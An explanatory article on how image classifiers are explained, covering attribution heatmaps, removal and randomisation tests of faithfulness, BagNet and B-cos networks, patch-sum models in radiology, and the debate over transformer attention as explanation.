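# How image classifiers are explained: interpretable networks, attention, prototypes, rules and generated explanations

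## Image classifiers, explanations and what makes an explanation faithful

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "pelican" or "albatross". Current classifiers are mostly neural networks, whose output depends on millions of numerical weights that a training procedure adjusts until the labels come out right. Nobody can tell why a network chose a label by reading its weights. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce an explanation, which is an account of what in the picture or the model led to the label.

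Explanations are needed in practice because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. Kamakshi and Krishnan (2023), in *Explainable Image Classification*, give the example of a network that tells pelicans from other birds by the water behind them. It does well on a dataset where pelicans sit on water but badly on pelicans anywhere else. An explanation showing that the network relied on the water would reveal this fault, which its accuracy score alone would not.

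### From pixels to a label

Most classifiers have two parts, a backbone $f$ that turns the image $x$ into features and a classifier head $g$ that turns the features into a prediction $\hat{y}$. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives this as $\hat{y} = g(f(x))$. Two kinds of backbone matter here, the convolutional network and the vision transformer.

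A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, layer after layer. Each filter responds strongly wherever the local pattern matches its weights. Early layers detect edges and contours, and later layers combine these into object parts. The last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid with one feature vector for each location. This grid is 14 by 14 in VGG-16, an older network still used as a test case.

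Many networks, ResNets among them, then average the vectors over all locations and take a weighted sum of the result for each class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, write this step as

$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

where $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of locations and $w^c_k$ is the weight of feature $k$ for class $c$. The result $S^c$ is the logit, the raw score for that class. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability supplies the label.

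Since the formula contains only sums, scoring every location first and then averaging the scores gives the same result. An early method called Class Activation Mapping does this and displays the location scores as a heatmap. However, by the last layer, each feature vector contains information from a large area of the picture, so a high score at one location may come from pixels elsewhere in that area.

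A vision transformer instead cuts the image into small squares (a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 squares of 16 by 16) and turns each square into a vector called a patch token. It also adds a vector called the classification token, which doesn't represent any square. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a set of weights for each token over all the tokens, then uses those weights to add a mixture of their contents to that token. After the last layer, the head of a standard vision transformer computes the logits from the classification token. Any two squares can exchange information within a single layer, so here too the final vector for a square also holds information from other squares.

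### Post-hoc or by design, local or global, faithful or plausible

A post-hoc explanation is one that somebody computes for a trained model without changing the model. It leaves accuracy untouched and works on networks already in use, but it is a second computation about the first, and it can be wrong. A model is interpretable by design when the explanation is a step of its own computation. That removes one source of error and usually constrains the architecture. Class Activation Mapping, for instance, needs the averaging step described above, which VGG-16 lacks. Selvaraju and colleagues report that the rebuilt VGG-16 put the wrong label first on 33.4% of ImageNet images, against 30.4% for the original. (ImageNet is the standard large collection of labelled photographs.)

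Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction on one image, while a global explanation describes how the model makes decisions across all images. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that an explanation can be faithful locally without being faithful globally, because a feature that matters to the model in general may play no part in a particular prediction, and vice versa. Water may be the pelican classifier's main cue overall but contribute nothing to its prediction for a photograph taken in a zoo.

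Most of the later argument depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. It can have either quality without the other. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes a heatmap that highlights a lesion in a breast scan, although altering that region hardly changes the prediction. Conversely, a map can accurately show that a model relies on something medically irrelevant, and a radiologist will think the map is broken.

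Agreement with human annotation is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A common test, the pointing game, counts a hit when the brightest point of a heatmap falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) object in *RISE* that if a network recognises cars partly by the road under them, such a test penalises a heatmap that correctly highlights the road.

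### Six post-hoc methods

Six post-hoc methods repeatedly serve as baselines for the more specialised systems. Each produces an attribution map, a heatmap that assigns every pixel or region a share of the credit for a class score.

Plain gradients are the oldest of these methods for deep image classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the score is to a very small change in that pixel. This method is weak when the score saturates. Once the evidence for a class is very strong, the score levels off and the derivative falls towards zero, even for the pixels that produced the score.

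Integrated Gradients repairs this by collecting gradients along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, begin at a baseline $x'$, usually a black image, move in a straight line to the real image $x$, and give pixel $i$ the credit

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The credits then add up to exactly $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For example, if $f$ rises linearly from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, its gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so plain gradients give the variable no credit. The path from 0 to 2 has slope 1 for its first half and slope 0 for its second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which equals the full change in $f$.

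Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with input $(1, 3)$ and a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, whereas an alternative method from economics gives each variable half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and the researchers call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

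Grad-CAM works on the last feature map instead of the pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the logit with respect to that map and average it over all locations to get one weight per feature. They then compute the weighted sum of the features at each location and keep only the positive values. This gives a coarse map, 14 by 14 for VGG-16, which they enlarge to the size of the image.

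The other three methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Occlusion comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. A region receives more credit the more the score drops when it is covered.

RISE replaces the single square with thousands of random masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for a ResNet-50. They made each mask by enlarging a random 7 by 7 grid of dark and clear cells and giving the cells soft edges. A pixel's importance is the average class score over the masks that left it visible.

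LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out random subsets of these, runs the classifier on each altered image, and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which superpixels are present, with more weight on images close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. They depend heavily on the segmentation, because LIME can divide credit only among the segments it is given. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) treats segmentation as a separate choice when LIME is applied to scanned documents. Superpixels cannot capture some behaviour under any segmentation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no set of superpixels can express the reason.

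These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They say most of the disagreement arises because the methods use different baselines, paths and ways of removing a feature, and so measure different things. That seems right, but a user still has several incompatible heatmaps and needs some outside check.

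### Testing an explanation by removing parts of the image

The usual check is to change the image based on the explanation. If a map gives a region most of the credit for a score, removing that region should lower the score. Petsiuk and colleagues measure this with two curves. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value, most important first, and plot the class probability against the fraction removed. A faithful map should make the curve drop early, so a small area under it is good. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred image and restore the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

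On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108, LIME 0.122, Grad-CAM 0.123 and occlusion 0.142. The order was the same for insertion area, from 0.727 for RISE down to 0.662 for occlusion. The deletion test somewhat favors RISE, because RISE builds its maps by darkening pixels and the test darkens pixels too.

A second version, single deletion, removes one region at a time and compares the ranking of the attributions with the ranking of the actual effects. Suppose an explanation divides an image into three regions:

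| Region | Attribution | Rank | Fall in logit on removal | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between the two ranks of a region and $n$ is the number of regions. The ranks differ by 1, 1 and 0, so $\rho = 1 - 12/24 = 0.5$. The explanation ranks the least important region correctly but swaps the top two. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a benchmark of computer-drawn birds with removable parts, averages $\rho$ over all test images and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, which turns 0.5 into 0.75. On that scale an uninformative ranking averages 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance.

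The deletion curve would show the same mistake. If the logit starts at 5 and the three effects simply add, removal in the order of the attributions lowers it to 4, then 1, then 0.5, while removal in the best order lowers it to 2, then 1, then 0.5. The first curve stays high for longer, so the area under it is larger.

Rank correlation ignores the size of attributions, so values of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 would have given the same 0.5. It also assumes that regions act separately. Hesse and colleagues state this assumption, but real networks may not satisfy it. If a beak and a tail are each enough to identify a species, removing either one alone changes little, so single deletion rates both as unimportant, even though removing them together would show that they matter.

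### Why blanked-out pixels mislead

A more serious problem is that the altered images are unlike the photographs the network was trained on. If a black rectangle replaces a bird's head, the network must extrapolate. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues gave this as a reason to distrust removal tests, since the score may fall simply because the image is strange. The replacement can even add evidence for a class. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas may be classified as "balloon", so they used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they used constant values, because classifiers too easily recover small blurred regions from the surroundings.

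Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the way of removing patches can affect a deletion test. They tested post-hoc maps for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes, and varied only the removal method. With black patches, a random ranking had a deletion area of 0.355 and the explanation methods lay between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test barely separated them from random. They then used attention masking, which leaves the pixels unchanged but blocks the chosen patch tokens inside the transformer so that they cannot influence the result. Random ranking now scored 0.512, while Grad-CAM scored 0.336. This is a single task, and the classifier was modest, with 57% accuracy on 116 test cases. Even so, a conclusion from the first test that the explanations were no better than random would have been an artefact of the black patches.

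Attention masking suits transformers. For other networks there are three common remedies, each with a drawback. The first is to replace the removed pixels with a synthetic background. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) does this for LIME, whose greyed-out samples are just as unrealistic as those of the deletion test. The result then depends on a second model, which may fill the gap left by a beak with a new beak, so that the feature is still there. The second, ROAR (remove and retrain), is to delete the top-ranked pixels throughout the dataset, train a new network and measure how far its accuracy falls. This takes a lot of computation, and the new network is not the one that the maps explained. The third, used by Hesse and colleagues, is to include birds with missing parts in the training set from the start, which is possible because they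 draw the birds themselves.

### Randomising the model

Another test changes the network instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the explanation after each step. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot have reflected that learning. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, to over 95% accuracy on the training set, and compared the heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

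Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of plain gradients that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed, however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. Grad-CAM's pass is a little less clear-cut, since on one measure of visual similarity its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the failing methods.

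With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions scrambled almost at once, and the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero. The outline persisted partly because the method multiplies gradients by the input, so the picture shows through whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a plain edge detector, which involves no trained model. Its output looked strikingly like some of the published heatmaps, which is probably the best short argument against judging explanations by eye.

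*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the test, showing that its outcome depends on the data and the task. When an image contains two objects and only one determines the label, Guided Backpropagation highlights the right object for a trained network and gives a visibly different map for a random one. It therefore passes these modified checks, as plain gradients do. A failure on ordinary photographs may be partly due to the photographs themselves, since the object is often the only thing in them with edges to highlight.

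*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the randomisation test to HiT, a transformer with interpretability built in, and finds that its maps change a great deal when the weights are randomised. The paper takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model really uses, but the result shows only that they depend on the weights, not that they reflect them correctly. Sarpong and Commey accordingly class the test as necessary but not sufficient.

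### Five families of explanation

Beyond these general-purpose heatmaps, researchers have developed five broad families of explanation, distinguished by what the explanation consists of. Interpretable networks restrict their computation so that its terms serve as the explanation. These terms can be contributions of image regions that add up to the logit, or scores for named attributes such as "striped wing". Attention-based explanations use the weights that determine how much a transformer's tokens draw on one another. Prototype networks show patches of training images that resemble parts of the new image. Rule-based systems give if-then statements about features that the network has detected. Generated explanations are either sentences about the image or altered versions of it that the classifier assigns to a different class. Removal tests need a ranking of image regions, which a heatmap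 provides directly. Before a rule or a sentence can be tested this way, someone has to decide which part of the image it refers to.

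## BagNets and B-cos networks, whose scores are sums over the image

Some networks compute a class score by adding up contributions from parts of the image. These contributions form a heatmap of how much each part mattered to the score, so nobody has to estimate one afterwards. BagNet does this by scoring small patches separately. B-cos networks let distant parts of the image interact, but keep every layer in a form that reduces to a weighted sum of pixels.

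### BagNet: averaging the scores of small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNet by replacing most of the 3 by 3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters. A 1 by 1 filter looks at a single location, so it doesn't enlarge the area of the picture that a feature vector depends on. That area remains a square of $q$ by $q$ pixels, with $q$ set to 9, 17 or 33, in a picture of 224 by 224. A linear classifier turns the 2,048 features of each patch $p$ into a score $s^c_p$ for each class $c$, and the logit is the average over all $N$ patches:

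$$S^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} s^c_p$$

Class Activation Mapping uses the same sum, but in BagNet the score at each location depends only on the patch there. The heatmap is therefore exact, in that its values average to the logit and each value comes only from the pixels it is drawn on.

So altering several parts of a picture that are more than $q$ pixels apart changes the logit by the sum of the changes that each alteration would cause alone. A beak and a tail that are far enough apart therefore can't mask each other's importance, though they can in an ordinary network. But the network also ignores how parts fit together. Brendel and Bethge remark that a picture of five loose wheels would carry more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

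Even so, BagNet does well on ImageNet. With 17-pixel patches, the correct label is among the five highest-scoring classes for 80.5% of images, about the level of AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning era in image recognition in 2012. With 33-pixel patches, this rises to 87.6%. Brendel and Bethge plot the accuracy for 9-pixel patches but don't give the number. They also report that BagNet's logits correlate with those of VGG-16 at 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches.

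The heatmaps reveal shortcuts like the water behind the pelican. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They recognise book jackets by the lettering, and so confuse them with T-shirts and websites. A BagNet classified one photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith", the apple, and the patches with the most evidence showed the apple-like edges of sliced cucumber.

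Brendel and Bethge also tested whether these heatmaps apply to ordinary networks. They masked the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels that each heatmap ranked highest, about an eighth of the picture, and recorded how much probability the leading class kept. In a ResNet-50, the leading class kept 0.528 when plain gradients chose the squares, 0.492 with Integrated Gradients and 0.263 with the heatmap of the 17-pixel BagNet. The BagNet heatmap therefore located the important regions better than the maps computed from the ResNet-50 itself, which suggests that ordinary networks also rely heavily on small local features. BagNet is not a full substitute for them, however, because VGG-16 showed a few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, and deeper networks showed more.

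BagNet's explanation is also exact only down to the patch, because the score for each 33-pixel square comes from a deep network as opaque as any other.

### The B-cos unit

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, left the reach of the filters alone and changed the basic unit instead. An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results, which gives $w^\top x = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos(x,w)$, where $\cos(x,w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A B-cos unit rescales the weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine:

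$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w^\top x$$

At $B=1$ this is an ordinary linear unit with weights of length 1. For an input of length 1, two such units whose weights have cosines of 0.5 and 0.9 with the input produce outputs of 0.5 and 0.9. At $B=2$ the outputs are $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so the better-aligned unit's output is 3.24 times the other's instead of 1.8 times.

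For a given input, the cosine factor is a number, so the unit still computes a weighted sum. Take $x = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\hat w = (0.8, 0.6)$, whose cosine is 0.96. The effective weights at $B=2$ are $0.96 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0.768, 0.576)$. Each of the two inputs contributes 0.461, and together they give the output of 0.922. An input with a different cosine would have different effective weights.

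A whole layer does the same with a matrix, so layer $l$ multiplies its input $a_l$ by a matrix $\tilde W_l(a_l)$ that depends on that input. Stacking $L$ layers multiplies the matrices together, and a product of matrices is again a matrix:

$$f(x) = \tilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\tilde W_2(a_2)\,\tilde W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x$$

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) extends the method to networks that process graphs and calls this property dynamic linearity, meaning that the output is a matrix $W(x)$ times the input, where $W(x)$ depends only on the input and the trained parameters. The explanation for class $c$ is a map made by multiplying row $c$ of $W(x)$ entry by entry with the image and adding up the colour channels at each pixel. The values in this map sum exactly to the logit for class $c$.

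This only works without bias terms, the constants that ordinary layers add to their outputs. With them the formula becomes $W(x)x + b(x)$, and $b(x)$ can't be attributed to any pixel. Böhle and colleagues therefore left out the bias terms. They also removed batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts the features, and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A B-cos network doesn't strictly need ReLU, since its units are already non-linear when $B$ is above 1. In most of their networks, each neuron consists of two B-cos units and passes on the larger output, which preserves the linear form.

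### Why the weights align with the input

The output of a B-cos unit can't exceed the length of its input, and reaches that limit only when the weights point in the same direction as the input. So the network can reach its highest possible output for an image only if the units in every layer align with their inputs. Böhle and colleagues train with a loss that keeps falling as the logit for the correct class rises and the logits for the other classes fall. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of the correct class. A larger $B$ strengthens this push, because it further reduces the output of badly aligned units.

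Two clusters of points illustrate the effect. At $B=1$ the best weights for the red cluster depend on the boundary between the two clusters, so they change when the other cluster moves. At high $B$ they point at the red cluster regardless of where the other cluster is.

The same limit means that a black pixel could never contribute, because its value (0, 0, 0) has zero length. Böhle and colleagues therefore encode each pixel with six numbers, the three colour values $r, g, b$ and their complements $1-r, 1-g, 1-b$. This encoding also lets them display the weights in $W(x)$ as a colour picture.

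The B-cos networks lost little or no accuracy. On ImageNet, the B-cos version of VGG-11 put the right label first on 69.6% of images, compared with 69.0% for the ordinary network. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.7% for ResNet-34, from 77.3% to 75.4% for Inception-v3, and from 74.4% to 73.3% for DenseNet-121, though longer training eliminated the difference for DenseNet-121.

The researchers tested the maps with the grid pointing game. They assembled 500 grids, each with nine images from different classes, and computed a map for each class. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct cell, so evenly spread attribution scores 11%. The B-cos maps scored close to the maximum on all four architectures, and no post-hoc method did as well on either the B-cos networks or the ordinary ones.

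*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extended the method to transformers. Attention fits the method because its output is a weighted sum of the tokens' contents, with weights computed from the input. The position codes that a vision transformer adds to its patch tokens, to mark where each patch lies, fit less well. They act like bias terms, so part of the score again cannot be attributed to any pixel.

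### Converting a trained network

B-cos networks had to be trained from scratch, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, showed how to convert an existing network instead. They start from the observation that an ordinary network is already a B-cos network with $B=1$ and bias terms, apart from some implementation details.

The first detail is the colour encoding. Standard networks subtract the mean from each colour channel, which turns a complement such as $1-r$ into the exact negative of the channel $r$. The output therefore stays the same if the first layer's weights for the three original channels are halved and the three new channels get the same halved weights with the sign reversed. ReLU can remain, since it outputs the larger of a weighted sum and zero. The weights can keep their original lengths, because a normalisation layer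 after the unit cancels any constant scaling.

After these steps the network computes the same function as before. Arya and colleagues then set $B$ to 2, set all the biases to zero and fine-tune. They also tried raising $B$ gradually, learning it, and letting the biases decay, but the abrupt change worked about as well. On average the converted networks matched the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch in about a fifth of the training time. Final accuracies on ImageNet, in percent, were as follows:

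| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| ViT-S (small transformer) | 74.4 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| ViT-L (large transformer) | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

The converted network beat the ordinary one in five of the twelve cases tested. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, which the ordinary networks didn't get. The two rows for ResNet-50 also suggest that training affects the comparison. The converted network scores 3.6 points lower than the ordinary network with the newer weights, which come from a longer training run with more data augmentation. The claim of "no loss of accuracy" therefore holds against ordinary networks with standard training, but not against the best available version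 of the same architecture.

Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space so that users can classify images with a written prompt such as "A photo of a cow". Maps for the model's actual image representation spread widely over the picture. They became much sharper when the researchers replaced that representation with an average weighted towards the locations most similar to the prompt. However, the sharper map exactly explains this new score, not the original score that CLIP's ordinary output depends on.

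### Grid patterns in chest X-rays

Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, found that B-cos maps of chest X-rays had a conspicuous grid pattern over the lungs. They traced it to the layers that shrink the feature map by keeping only every second location. If the features vary too quickly from one location to the next, this sampling creates a false regular pattern. The effect, called aliasing, also makes striped shirts shimmer on television. Aliasing affects $W(x)$, so it appears in the map, which is faithful to the network's computation.

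The grid therefore correctly showed how the network weighted the pixels, even if it looked useless to a radiologist. Smoothing the map afterwards would have made it more plausible but less faithful. The researchers instead changed the network to remove fine detail from the features before it discards locations. One version blurs the features, and the other cuts off their high frequencies.

On a pneumonia dataset with a ResNet-50 backbone, the overlap between the maps and the radiologists' boxes rose from 4.7% to around 10%. With a larger backbone, ConvNeXt-base, it rose only from 1.4% to about 2%. All the B-cos versions with this backbone detected about 80% of pneumonia cases, against 45% for the ordinary network, but their accuracy was about two points lower, so they must also have produced more false alarms. On a second dataset with 14 findings, the frequency-cutting version detected fewer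 cases than the plain B-cos network, 31.5% against 44.8%.

### Why an exact sum is not enough

The fact that B-cos maps sum exactly to the output is not enough to show that they are faithful, although advocates of B-cos networks argue that it is. An ordinary ReLU network has the same property, apart from its bias terms. For any given image, each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it. With that pattern fixed, the network is linear, and its output is $W(x)x + b(x)$, where $W(x)$ is the gradient. If the network has no bias terms, the gradient multiplied by the image therefore also sums exactly to the logit.

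Yet these maps localise poorly. On the grid pointing game, Arya and colleagues measured 21.4% for the linear form of an ordinary ResNet-18 and 87.4% for a B-cos ResNet-18. Bias terms explain part of the difference. Keeping the biases during conversion gave a score of only 47.2%, against 87.6% without them. But removing the biases isn't sufficient. Böhle and colleagues trained bias-free networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, with values of $B$ from 1 to 2.5. Localisation improved markedly as $B$ rose, even though the maps of all these networks sum exactly, so the improvement must come from alignment. Accuracy fell from 93.5% at $B=1$ to 92.4% at $B=2.5$.

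Alignment makes an explanation easier to read because it reduces cancellation between the inputs' contributions. Suppose two inputs, each equal to 1, together produce a score of 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give that score, and so do weights of 100 and −99. Both explanations are exact, but a reader learns very little from the second because its large contributions almost cancel. In a perfectly aligned unit, $\hat w = x/\lVert x\rVert$, so input $i$ contributes $x_i^2/\lVert x\rVert$, which is never negative, and nothing can cancel. Training pushes a deep network towards this ideal, but the network only approaches it.

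Another limitation of B-cos maps is that they divide up the score the network gave but don't predict exactly what would happen if a region were missing. They treat the cosine factors as constants, although these also depend on the image. In the two-input example above, the second input contributed 0.461, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 0.538, from 0.922 to 0.384, because the cosine changes as well. In BagNet's map, which also divides up the score, patches that don't overlap the altered region keep the same contributions.

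Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, ran a removal test on text classifiers. They hid the words that each explanation ranked highest and averaged the fall in the predicted probability over several amounts of hidden text. For a B-cos version of the language model BERT that sorts news by topic, the probability fell by an average of 64 points with the model's own explanation and 58 with LIME's. The built-in explanation was better, but by much less than the grid scores for images would suggest.

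The grid game shows only that a map distinguishes one photograph from another. The pelican and the water would sit in the same cell, so a map that confused the two would still receive a perfect score. The visual appeal of the colour pictures is even weaker evidence, because aligned weights resemble the input by construction, and the bright parts of the map will therefore look like the object.

### What a pixel map leaves unsaid

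A contribution map shows where the evidence lies, but not which feature the network responded to there. If a bird's wing is bright on the map, the reason could be its colour, its stripes or its outline. B-cos networks partly solve this problem, because $W(x)$ can be derived for any unit in any layer. Böhle and colleagues used it to inspect single neurons in the 87th layer of a DenseNet-121, and found some that responded to wheels, faces or eyes in many sizes and poses. Several others responded to watermarks, which can help a classifier if they occur mainly in certain classes. However, the researchers had to name these features themselves by looking at the pictures, and a class score depends on far more neurons than anyone can inspect this way.

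Another remedy is to subtract the runner-up class's map from the map for the top-scoring class. The difference sums to the gap between the two logits, so it shows which regions favoured the top class over the runner-up. This helps with uncertain predictions, where the two maps may highlight much the same object.

### Patch sums in transformers and radiology

Recent work has applied BagNet's idea to newer backbones. HiT, the transformer to which *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied the randomisation test, prevents the patch tokens from exchanging information through attention. Each layer adds an attention-weighted sum of the patch tokens' contents to the classification token, and no other operation changes that token. The final classification token is therefore a sum over patches and layers, and because the head is linear, the logit splits into one contribution from each term.

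This sum is exact, but the patches aren't independent as they are in BagNet. The attention weights add up to one, so covering one patch changes the weights of the others. The restriction also lowers accuracy more than the B-cos unit does. HiT reached 75.0% on ImageNet, against 83.6% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Without averaging neighbouring tokens between layers, its accuracy fell to 71.5%, but the averaging makes the map coarser because four tokens then share the credit equally. In a smaller version, replacing the averaging with a convolution raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but it mixed information between patches, which undermined the explanation.

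HiT's own maps did better in removal tests than post-hoc maps of the same network. On ImageNet, their area under the insertion curve was 0.57, against 0.49 for Grad-CAM. HiT's maps also beat B-cos maps on curves that the paper rescaled to compare models.

In chest radiology the loss of accuracy was much smaller. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) cuts each X-ray into 64 separate squares, runs the same EfficientNetV2-S network on each and averages the logits. The model was trained on 223,414 images. Its AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random image with the finding above a random one without it, was 0.907 over ten findings, against 0.908 for the same network applied to the whole image. Over all 14 findings it was 0.902 against 0.911, with a particularly marked drop for pneumonia. Most of these findings can evidently be detected from local evidence alone.

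The brightest point of the patch map fell inside the radiologists' outline in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 81.4% for a radiologist. On overlap with the outline, MedicalPatchNet scored highest when false alarms and missed findings were included, but a variant of Grad-CAM scored highest on correct detections alone (0.238 against 0.168).

Wienholt and colleagues warn against treating such scores as a measure of faithfulness. In one image, the model wrongly predicted a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the map highlighted a chest tube, the usual treatment for that condition, which showed that the model had relied on a shortcut. Wienholt and colleagues can also smooth the blocky maps by averaging them over shifted copies of the image. The smoothed map is easier to read, but it combines scores from several slightly different inputs, so it no longer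 breaks down a single prediction.

Summing the scores of separate patches cannot capture some diagnoses. Lung congestion, for example, often appears as an enlarged heart together with shadows on both sides, and no 64-pixel square contains both signs. A bias that affects the whole image, such as the contrast typical of one manufacturer's machine, raises all patch scores about equally. The map's sum is still exact, but the map looks nearly uniform and doesn't show the cause.

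## Vision transformers explained by their attention

A standard vision transformer mixes information between patches in every layer, so its logits don't split into separate patch scores. But as part of every prediction, it computes attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. Many people use these weights directly as a heatmap.

### From queries and keys to a heatmap

An attention layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, and softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The layer then averages the values with these weights and adds the result to the token. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention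 Visualization*, write this for all tokens at once as

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d_h$ is the length of each of these vectors, and row $i$ of $A$ contains the weights for token $i$.

ViT-Base, a common test model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Each head computes attention with its own learned matrices, so every image produces 144 attention matrices. The simplest heatmap averages the heads of the last layer and takes the row for the classification token. Its 196 weights on the patches form a 14 by 14 grid. Since the final classifier uses only the classification token, it seems natural to interpret the bright squares as "where the model looks".

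This reading ignores the values. Suppose the classification token gives one patch a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1. If the first patch's value adds nothing to the logit and the second's would add 10 at a weight of 1, the first patch contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, although the first is nine times brighter in the heatmap.

Convolutional networks also used trained attention modules. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) includes a model with one such module, CBAM. It multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1, then does the same for each location. Attention branch networks get their location weights from a side branch that also learns to classify. Either method's location weights can be shown as a heatmap, but a high weight only lets features through and doesn't show which class they supported.

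### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument over attention weights began with text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied classifiers that read a text word by word and average the words' vectors, weighted by attention. They compared these weights with two other measures of importance, the gradient for each word and the change in the output when they left the word out. The weights didn't correlate consistently with either measure.

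Jain and Wallace then kept the trained network but replaced its attention weights. They first shuffled the weights, then searched for ones that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that both procedures found many such alternatives. Jain and Wallace argued that if very different heatmaps are compatible with the same output, the original is hard to call a meaningful explanation.

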